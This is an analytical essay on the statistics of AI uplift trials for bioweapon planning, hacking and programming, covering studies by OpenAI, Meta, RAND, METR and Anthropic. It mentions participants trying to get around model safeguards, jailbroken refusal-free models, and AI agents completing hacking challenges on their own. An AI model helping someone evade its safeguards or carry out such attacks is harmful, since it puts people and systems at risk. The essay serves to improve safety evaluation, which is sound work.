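A larger sample would have settled the dispute over significance, but it would not have solved two other problems with the study. Researchers who run uplift trials seem to worry more about such problems. The difficulties they described to Paskov and colleagues were in defining an effect, attributing it to the AI and generalising from it, rather than in estimating it statistically.

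The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, which confounds the comparison between them. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, with its safeguards, because OpenAI gave the unrestricted model only to the vetted experts, who worked under in-person supervision at a secure site.

The experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy and the students 0.25. This might mean that GPT-4 is more useful to people who already know biology, or that it is more useful without safeguards. The study can't separate these explanations, because only experts had the research version and only students had the standard one. OpenAI stratified by skill, randomising each cohort separately, which makes the comparison within each cohort fair but doesn't remove the confound between cohorts.

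Some evidence suggests that the safeguards mattered. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The research version also differed in other ways. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard model listed 10. On the other hand, about half of the students used language models every day, and very few of the experts did, so the students may have been better at using the model they were given.

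The gap between the two gains may also be due to chance. If total accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in every group, which is close to the largest value consistent with the footnote, the 95% interval for the 0.63-point gap would run from about −0.8 to 2.0. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, partly because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

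The students' result measures the effect of GPT-4 with its safeguards. It is therefore relevant to a public release but a poor guide to what a beginner could do with an unrestricted model, such as one that someone has stolen or jailbroken.

OpenAI corrected this in its next trial. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research-only version without refusals. Comparing the two versions among novices shows the effect of the safeguards, and comparing experts with novices on the same version shows whether skill matters. But with six groups instead of four, the trial needs more participants overall for each comparison to be as precise. The card reports the results as pass rates, so the trial also has the drawbacks of a cut-off.

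### Longer answers can look more complete

The other problem is that the grades may reflect what participants wrote down rather than what they found. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details. Language models produce long lists by default, and a participant can copy them. Someone searching the internet may find the same details, recognise that they are important and still not write them down.

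The gains in completeness, 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, could therefore partly reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they found out. OpenAI raised this possibility and called for further investigation. The accuracy scores may have the same weakness, although OpenAI discussed it only for completeness. Graders gave accuracy points for including the key steps, so a participant who knew a step but left it out would lose those points, and possibly the points for later steps too.

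This bias makes a false alarm more likely, and a larger trial would not remove it. Hiding the group assignments from the graders does not remove it either, because a grader can reward a longer answer without knowing which group it came from. *Principles and Guidelines* lists verbosity among the ways AI can raise scores without improving the ability a trial is meant to measure.

Adjusting the scores for answer length would remove part of the real effect along with the artefact, since some answers are longer because the model gave the participant useful information.

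It is better to make the written answers comparable from the start. Gupta and colleagues gave participants in Amazon's trial a structured form to fill in and a sample plan showing how much detail to provide. They also told the technical graders not to penalise brief bullet points if a plan covered the necessary steps and the participant could probably have added more detail with more time. This should reduce the advantage of long answers, but graders must guess what a participant knew. Researchers could instead set a word limit for everyone, or have an examiner question participants about their answers after taking away the AI.

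OpenAI has since also used tests with no participants. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it had models answer long-form questions about the same five stages and scored their accuracy with an AI grader it had checked against a biosecurity expert. Versions of the gpt-oss models that didn't refuse requests appeared able to bring together relevant information for all five stages. This method avoids differences in how thoroughly people take notes, but it can't show how much better a person would do with the model than with the internet alone.

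## Hacking trials: practice between the first and second attempt

RAND and OpenAI compared people who had AI with other people who did not. In Meta's test of Llama 3, each participant attacked one practice computer without the model and then another with it. Comparing each person's two attempts cancels out much of the variation in skill that weakened RAND's exercise. But everyone had the model on the second attempt, so practice and fatigue could also have changed the scores, and Meta could not separate their effects from the model's.

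### Meta's study of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 62 Meta employees, of whom 31 were experts in breaking into computer systems and 31 were novices with other technical backgrounds. Everyone spent an hour attacking one machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a second machine with a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B.

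The machines came from Hack The Box, a service where people practise hacking on deliberately vulnerable systems. Each attack had four phases, from finding out what was running on the target to taking full control of it. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead checked their claims against transcripts of what they had typed.

| With the model, compared with the first hour | Novices | Experts |
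|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more (39, up from 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s faster | 1 min 44 s faster |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |

No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The time savings cover only people who reached the same phase in both hours, so they leave out anyone who got stuck before that phase in either hour.

Meta described these results in different ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported "insignificant uplift over having open access to the internet without an LLM". In the main text of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan and colleagues called the uplift negligible, but in the appendix they wrote that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or bias had produced the differences.

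The best evidence is in the appendix, which reports that novices completed an average of 1.03 phases without the model and 1.26 with it. If the change between a novice's two scores had a standard deviation of one phase, the 95% confidence interval for the model's effect would run from about 14% fewer phases to 57% more, which is too wide to conclude that the uplift is negligible. The p-values come from a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach an event. In its standard form, this test treats the two sets of results as coming from different people, so it loses the main advantage of testing each person twice.

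### How the order of attempts can distort the result

More participants would have narrowed the interval but would not have solved the problem of order. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that people might have used techniques in the second hour that they had learned in the first, which would make the model look better than it was. They also listed two problems that could make it look worse. Some sessions may have run over into people's meetings, leaving them short of time with the model, and some participants may have let the model finish long answers to give the observers a complete record.

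Meta did prevent one other distortion by randomly choosing which machine each person attacked first, so a harder machine could not come second for everyone.

The following invented cases show how much the order can matter. In each, novices complete an average of 1.0 phases in the first hour, without AI, and 1.2 in the second, with AI.

| Invented case | Effect of AI | Practice | Fatigue | Harder second task | Measured change |
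|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice imitates uplift | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Fatigue hides uplift | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| A harder task hides uplift | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

Researchers would measure a 20% gain in all three cases, close to the 22% among Meta's novices. Yet the AI adds nothing in the first case and at least half a phase in the other two. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the scores, because nobody made a second attempt without AI.

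Comparing novices with experts doesn't solve this either. The novices improved and the experts did not, which may mean the model was more useful to novices. But novices probably also had more to gain from an hour's practice.

### Starting half the participants with the AI

The usual remedy is a crossover design. A random half of the participants work first without the AI and then with it, while the other half do the reverse. Practice and fatigue then affect both sets of scores equally.

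Let τ be the effect of the AI, and let π be the period effect, the average change between the first and second attempts that would happen anyway. The average changes in the two groups are:

- **Without AI, then with it:** π + τ
- **With AI, then without it:** π − τ

τ is half the difference between these changes, and π is half their sum. Suppose the first group improves by 0.7 phases and the second gets worse by 0.3. The effect of the AI is then (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 phases, and the period effect is (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2 phases.

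Researchers also need to vary which task comes with the AI. With two tasks, there are four possible sequences. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), which compared two tools that help programmers judge possible security flaws, used all four. Its participants got to know the programming software beforehand, so that unfamiliarity would not count against whichever tool came first.

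Crossovers are practical in hacking studies too. In an experiment on hackers' psychological biases for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, the designers wrote two versions of each challenge, with similar aims but enough differences to limit how much practice on one helped with the other. They also varied the order of the conditions between groups.

### Skills that outlast the AI

A crossover has its own weakness, carry-over, in which people who start with the AI may learn something from it and still know it when they work alone. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of defensive security work, participants reported learning a lot from a language model while trying to detect intrusions. In Meta's study, 22 of the 31 novices said the model had helped them learn faster or more efficiently.

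If carry-over adds λ to the second score of people who started with the AI, their average change becomes π + λ − τ, and the estimated effect of the AI becomes τ − λ/2. With a true effect of 0.5 phases and a carry-over of 0.4, researchers would measure an effect of only 0.3, because what people learned from the AI also raised their later scores without it. Carry-over can also exaggerate the uplift, if people who let the AI do the work in the first hour miss out on practice and do worse in the second.

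In drug trials, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second. Waiting helps less here because people may remember what they learned for a long time.

Researchers can test for carry-over, but the test is rarely informative. They add up each person's two scores and compare the totals between groups, because carry-over raises the total only for those who started with the AI. This compares different people, so differences in skill add noise again. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5, the estimate of carry-over has 12 times the variance of the estimated AI effect, so detecting a carry-over as large as the AI effect would take about 12 times as many people.

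A safer design would have required only a small change to Meta's study. Everyone could have worked without the model in the first hour, and a random half could have received it in the second. Both groups would have had the same practice, and nobody would have learned anything from the AI before working alone. The first score could also have served as a pretest to adjust for skill, as described earlier.

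The drawback is that this takes more people than a crossover. For 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, the approximate totals are:

| Correlation between a person's two scores | Two groups, one task | Two groups after a shared first task | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 126 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 116 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 96 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 64 | 20 |

If the correlation between a person's two scores is ρ, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with two groups and one task. The study of code-checking tools put the saving at roughly half, which is what the formula gives when the two scores are unrelated. That half comes from using everyone twice. Cancelling out differences in skill can add a large further saving. With a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs only a quarter as many people, although each of them does two tasks.

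For a safety decision, the shared first task seems worth the extra recruits whenever the AI could teach people something useful. In a crossover trial, people who use the AI first can carry what they learned into their attempt without it, which makes the AI look safer than it is. A crossover trial small enough to be attractive is too small to detect this carry-over.

### Later trials with people in both groups

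Researchers now usually compare separate groups. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, 15 randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

RAND did the same in a hacking trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete attack.

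On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with more technical experience. Most uplift estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates there show little about what AI added.

An 18-point gain is not obviously small. If half the participants were novices, and 20% of the novices without AI completed the easiest chain, the 95% interval would run from about −2 to +38 points. At the upper end, AI would nearly triple the completion rate.

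Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift and suggested that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. This is a good reason to score each step separately, since a count of completed attacks leaves out people who got much further than they would have alone but didn't finish.

The results on speed are harder to interpret because they cover only people who completed a challenge. Among them, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who finished with AI may differ in skill from those who finished without it. For example, if AI helps weaker people finish challenges they would otherwise have failed, their slow times will make the speed-up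 look smaller.

The models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The result therefore partly reflects how well the models' safeguards worked, as it did for the students in OpenAI's study.

Another recent study came closer to a crossover. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 novices and 24 experts to reverse engineer two programs, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The study randomized which program each person saw first and which one came with AI. Two researchers marked the participants' explanations, and the main measure was marks per minute. Novices earned 98% more marks per minute with AI (p = 0.03), while experts showed no significant change.

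The novices' result is fairly convincing, and the study may have understated it in two ways. First, people could reuse a general technique that the AI taught them when they later worked without it, which would shrink the measured gain. Basque and colleagues argued that random assignment and very different programs had dealt with carry-over. Random assignment balances practice, but it can't prevent this reuse. Second, they compared the scores with and without AI as if different people had produced them, which makes the p-value too large if a person's two scores are positively correlated.

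On the other hand, one program may have been easier. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty among people working without AI. But across all participants, the average mark was more than a point higher on a scale from 0 to 8 for one program than for the other, and this was true of both novices and experts. If more novices had the AI on the easier program, that would account for some of the gain.

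The claim that AI raised novices to the level of experts is weaker. It is based on finding no significant difference between groups of only 24 people, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real gap.

Much larger samples don't always provide better evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The 95% interval for that gap is about 18 to 36 points, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But the teams weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in skill or commitment could account for the gap.

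### When an agent can finish the task alone

Meta's participants had to copy text between a chat window and the machine they were using. An AI agent can run commands itself and use the results to choose its next step, which changes what a trial with people can show.

RAND published its hacking trial in May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, an agent, running two newer models, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder challenges.

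The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone who could install the agent could now carry out such attacks. That is plausible, but the researchers typed the instructions themselves. A trial with novices could test whether they could install the agent, ask for the right thing and notice when it had stalled.

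Agents have also caught up with people on the reverse-engineering tasks. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the two programs from Basque and colleagues' study. On both programs, three of the models passed a test meant to rule out scores more than one point below those of the best human participants. In the earlier study, experts had gained little from using AI as an assistant.

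A person can even limit what an AI achieves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest. Poor instructions and missing context often limited their results. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agents and models on the same challenges without human direction, and the best would have come second overall. The study had no control group without AI, so it can't measure uplift. But it shows why a small effect in a human trial may reflect how people used the model more than what the model can do, since a real attacker could let the agent work without direction.

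Developers should therefore run the agent alone on every task in a human trial. If the agent succeeds, a non-significant result among the participants is no reason to think the model is safe. If it fails, the human trial is still necessary, because a person and an agent together may succeed where neither would alone.

Once agents succeed reliably, even a small trial can detect their effect. If nine of ten people with an agent complete an attack and one of ten without an agent does, the p-value is about 0.001. Crossover trials also lose some of their advantage, because a person's skill no longer predicts their result when the agent does the work. The measured uplift then depends mostly on how many people in the control group succeed, which depends on how hard a task the researchers choose.

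Harder tasks may not stay useful for long. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the models worked autonomously and that the network had no planted route for an attacker to find.

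Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would be more realistic but more expensive, and their results would be harder to compare because they would depend on the defenders' skill. Researchers would then have to balance that skill between the groups, as they do with the attackers' skill.

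## METR's programmer trials: learning the tool and refusing to work without it

In Meta's study, gains from an hour of hacking practice could be mistaken for uplift from the model. Getting used to the AI is a separate problem, because people's results with it depend partly on how well they use it. The most detailed evidence comes from ordinary programming. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, ran trials in 2025 and 2026 in which experienced programmers did some of their own work with AI and some without it. In the first trial, AI slowed them down. In the second, METR stopped trusting its estimate because programmers kept avoiding work they might have to do without AI.

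### Why faster programming is a safety question

AI developers treat faster AI research as a risk because it could leave less time to find and fix problems in each new model. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, which it calls Critical, is a fivefold acceleration lasting several months, according to the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. A model that reaches this level needs safeguards while it is still under development, even if there are no plans to release it. Anthropic makes a looser commitment for its own threshold, promising to pursue the goals in its public safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

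Faster programming is only one part of faster research. Anthropic reworded its threshold because readers could take it to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. But direct evidence from inside AI companies is hard to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's own programming trials, by contrast, come with public data and a long account of what might have gone wrong.

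### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial of 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

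METR therefore randomised tasks rather than people. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, as in a crossover trial, but random assignment mixed the two kinds of task together, so the benefits of practice did not all go to one condition. But programmers could choose the order of their tasks. If they did the tasks without AI when they had the most energy, AI would look less helpful than it was.

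| | Change in time when AI was available |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The measured figure comes from this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. Logarithms turn a percentage change into an addition, so the effect of AI is e^β − 1, and a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecast serves as a pretest. Without it, the raw averages give a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the AI condition getting slightly harder tasks by chance. That imbalance was not statistically significant (p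 = 0.28), but it still affected the estimate.

The 246 tasks came from only 16 programmers, which limits how far the result applies to anyone else. When Becker and colleagues resampled programmers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The main interval starts just two points above zero, so a slightly wider one could include no effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that effects vary between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics, and estimated that repeated trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. That range depends heavily on the assumption, but it is a reason not to assume that other trials would also find 19%.

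The setting was also hard for AI. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and there was moderate evidence that AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones. One said that using an unfamiliar tool for the first time would have taken three hours longer without AI. A slowdown among experts working on code they know well is therefore poor evidence of how AI affects beginners attempting something dangerous.

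### Novelty, skill and expectation

Novelty effects, whether early enthusiasm or clumsiness, are temporary, while skill lasts and can keep growing for months as users learn which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. Expectancy is the effect of knowing that one has the AI. Drug trials can control for it with a placebo, but chatbot trials can't, because people know when they are using a chatbot.

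| Problem | Effect on measured uplift | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Early enthusiasm | Too high | Run-in period, effects by week |
| Early clumsiness | Too low | Run-in period, effects by week |
| Skill still growing | Too low for a practised user | Logged experience, long follow-up |
| Expecting AI to help | Too high if it raises effort, too low if it causes overuse | Expectations recorded beforehand, outcomes that don't rely on self-report |

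In a run-in period, everyone practises with the AI before the trial starts, and researchers ignore those results. The practice task should have nothing to do with the real one, or the control group will learn from the AI too. Estimating the effect separately for each week then shows whether it has settled. Suppose that three trials found the following reductions in working time:

| Invented pattern | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
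|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm fades | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Clumsiness passes | −10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Skill keeps growing | −10% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

After one week, the first tool looks best by a wide margin. The second and third look identical for a month, so a four-week trial could not distinguish a short adjustment period from the start of a long period of improvement. The model also has to stay the same throughout the trial, because an update halfway through could look like learning.

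In Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, novices' confidence in AI fell as the weeks went by.

METR's trial included some of these checks. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, so METR gave live training at the start. The slowdown changed little when Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight tasks each programmer did with AI. They also grouped tasks by the programmer's hours of experience with Cursor and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

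METR's trial is not good evidence about how learning the tool affects programmers' speed, because one person's data could create or remove the effect. METR originally had data from only one programmer with more than 50 hours of experience with the tool. That programmer was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the tool took a long time to master. After publication, a second programmer, who had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, reported a mistake in their original survey answer. AI had slowed this programmer down, and including their tasks brought the speed-up in the experienced group to roughly zero.

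Another weakness of logged experience is that researchers don't assign it at random. People who find AI useful will tend to use it more, so experienced users may do better even if practice teaches them nothing. Becker and colleagues pointed out that long use can also erode people's ability to work without AI. That would widen the gap between aided and unaided work by making the unaided work worse. Researchers can check for this by testing whether tasks without AI take longer towards the end of the trial.

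The trial showed clear signs of expectancy effects. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism kept programmers using the AI even when it didn't help, although they were free to ignore it. Several participants said that being in the experiment had led them to overuse it. Those who reported experimenting with the AI, or using it as much as possible, had a larger slowdown than those who used it normally, but the difference was not clear enough to be conclusive.

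Expectations could also have distorted the times, which programmers reported themselves. Screen recordings showed a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% in self-reports on the same tasks, so self-reporting probably added little bias. The recordings can't show whether people worked differently because they knew which condition they were in. Paskov and colleagues list participants' expectations and uneven skill with AI among the problems that researchers know from other kinds of trial but that standard remedies don't adequately address.

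### Programmers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Between them they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
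| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates differs significantly from zero. The returning programmers' result differs from that of the first trial, with a p-value of about 0.02 if one treats the trials as independent. But this change can't be credited to better models alone, because the programmers had also had more practice, six of the original 16 did not return, and the tasks were different.

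METR called the new data an "unreliable signal", mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

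Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the programmer withholds 30 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 11%. The coin flip still makes a fair comparison, but only for the tasks that programmers are willing to do without AI. Recruiting more programmers who withhold the same kinds of tasks would not correct the estimate.

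Selective participation also happened after random assignment, which is worse. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of these tasks. Losing the slowest no-AI tasks this way makes AI look less useful. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares tasks by their assigned condition, can't correct this by itself because an unfinished task has no completion time. A fixed time limit would help because researchers could then count an abandoned task as a failure.

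The first trial had little of this problem. Programmers left unfinished seven tasks assigned without AI and six assigned with it, not counting those they dropped deliberately for reasons such as difficulty. Among programmers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown with AI was still 21%. One participant did say afterwards that they would probably not take part again, because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work.

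METR concluded that its new figures were probably a lower bound on the speed-up. This is reasonable, but it assumes that programmers know which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial had shown how wrong they could be. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested this assumption on the published data. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the forecasts seem to be somewhat informative, though much less than the programmers thought. TFD raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20% by assuming that half the tasks and programmers were missing and that AI would have given them unusually large speed-ups. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speed-up, and the data cannot show how much AI would have helped with tasks that nobody submitted.

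In a safety trial, this bias makes the AI look safer than it is. The people most reluctant to join a control group may be those who benefit most from AI, and a trial without them will tend to understate what a capable user could do with it. Researchers can record who declines and why, pay people enough to accept either condition, and promise the control group access to the AI afterwards.

### Designs that let everyone keep their AI

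METR considered replacing the trial with shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or returning to fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. It also considered randomising people instead of tasks. This would stop programmers from holding back tasks in case they were assigned to do them without AI, but even more programmers might refuse to join because they could end up with no AI at all, and the trial would have less statistical power.

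METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. After about 4.4 hours, participants with Fable 5 had done as well as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

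This design separates the effect of better models from the effect of more skilled users, which the second trial could not do. The software could also hide the assignment from participants by hiding the model's name, at least until they guessed. But the pilot covers a single task and measures one model's advantage over another. That leaves the "boiling frog" problem for a safety decision, because Opus 4.6 may already have provided a great deal of uplift over no AI.

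METR has also tried methods that need no control group. One project used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

Surveys are cheap and don't require anyone to give up AI, but they are a poor substitute for a trial. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers' estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable to AI. METR examined seven people in the survey who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. More experienced users reported larger gains, which could be because skill grows with use or because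 the people who gained most kept using AI.

### Uplift now and uplift after practice

METR's first trial estimated how much AI helped one group of people in early 2025, given their skill with it at the time. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool that month might want this number, but a safety claim usually has to cover a longer period. A released model may stay in use for years, a determined attacker can spend months learning to use it, and nobody can withdraw it if its weights are public.

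In a METR post, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026), Luca Righetti writes that trials like Active Site's measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it. In that trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although doing so might have helped them troubleshoot their experiments. Other companies may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Righetti thinks trials may therefore understate real-world capability, but adds that nobody yet knows whether they do.

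An estimate of current uplift can be enough when a decision is easy to reverse. Righetti suggests running thorough trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model, so that a developer can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem. This doesn't work for a model with public weights, because the developer can't recall it. For such a model, researchers need to recruit people who already use AI well, or train participants until the weekly estimates stop rising, and then test them on a task they haven't seen.

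Users also learn what to use AI for. METR (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code, where each item takes an hour without AI. AI halves the time for code and leaves the time for documents unchanged. The original four documents and four pieces of code now take six hours, so productivity on the old tasks rises by 33%. If the programmer still spends four hours on each type of work, they produce four documents and eight pieces of code. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so productivity on the new tasks rises by 50%.

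If people choose their tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new tasks. The gap between those two can be large. In a second example, where code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

Most misuse trials fix the task in advance. If the researchers chose a route that made sense before AI, their result resembles the gain on old tasks and will tend to understate the benefit to an attacker who can switch to a route that suits the AI better. Letting participants choose among several routes to the same goal would capture some of that benefit, but they would need enough practice with the AI to choose well.

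## Anthropic's bioweapons-planning trials: ratios, ceilings and thresholds

METR measured uplift in time, and there is no limit to how many times faster AI can make someone. Anthropic has mostly measured it by having experts mark written plans, and marks normally can't exceed 100%. In May 2025, one of these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than earlier Claude models. Anthropic had two thresholds for the ratio between the groups' scores, and the higher one was apparently impossible to reach.

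### The trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and a less capable model, Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Each treatment group also had one of the two models, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's description does not mention random assignment, or whether the markers knew who had used Claude.

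| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All participants made critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to ruin a plan.

Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 scored below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to it to rule out dangerous uplift. It released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy then tied to its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

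Few developers had evidence of this kind for their latest models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it compared.

### A threshold above the top of the scale

If the control group averages 25% and nobody can score more than 100%, the ratio can't exceed 4. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that a ratio of 5 would require a score of 125%. They acknowledged that the scale might extend past 100%, since Anthropic had not published its range.

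The alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic did not define raw uplift, but if it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the treatment group would have to score 105% to reach the threshold. Ho and Berg suggested another formula, the difference divided by the treatment group's score. If the treatment group scores R times as high as the control group, this equals 1 − 1/R, which is 0.8 exactly when R is 5. The two thresholds would then be equivalent, which may be why Anthropic quoted them together.

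The lower threshold was reachable, since a treatment group averaging 70% would have had a ratio of 2.8. But the highest possible ratio depends on how well the control group does:

| Control group's score | Highest possible ratio | Ratio if the Opus 4 group scores 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 22.5% | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.6 |

If the control group had scored 40%, even a perfect treatment score would have been only 2.5 times as high. That ratio is below 2.8, so any model would have counted as an acceptable risk under Anthropic's thresholds.

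### How a few points change the ratio

The table also shows how unstable the ratio is. If the control group's average had been 2.5 points lower, Opus 4's ratio would have reached the lower threshold. In a group of nine, one person scoring 22.5 points lower would be enough to lower the average that much. The Opus 4 group's average would have had to be seven points higher for the ratio to reach the same threshold.

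For average scores T (treatment) and C (control), with standard errors s_T and s_C, one can get an approximate 95% interval by dividing and multiplying the ratio by:

exp(1.96 × √((s_T/T)² + (s_C/C)²))

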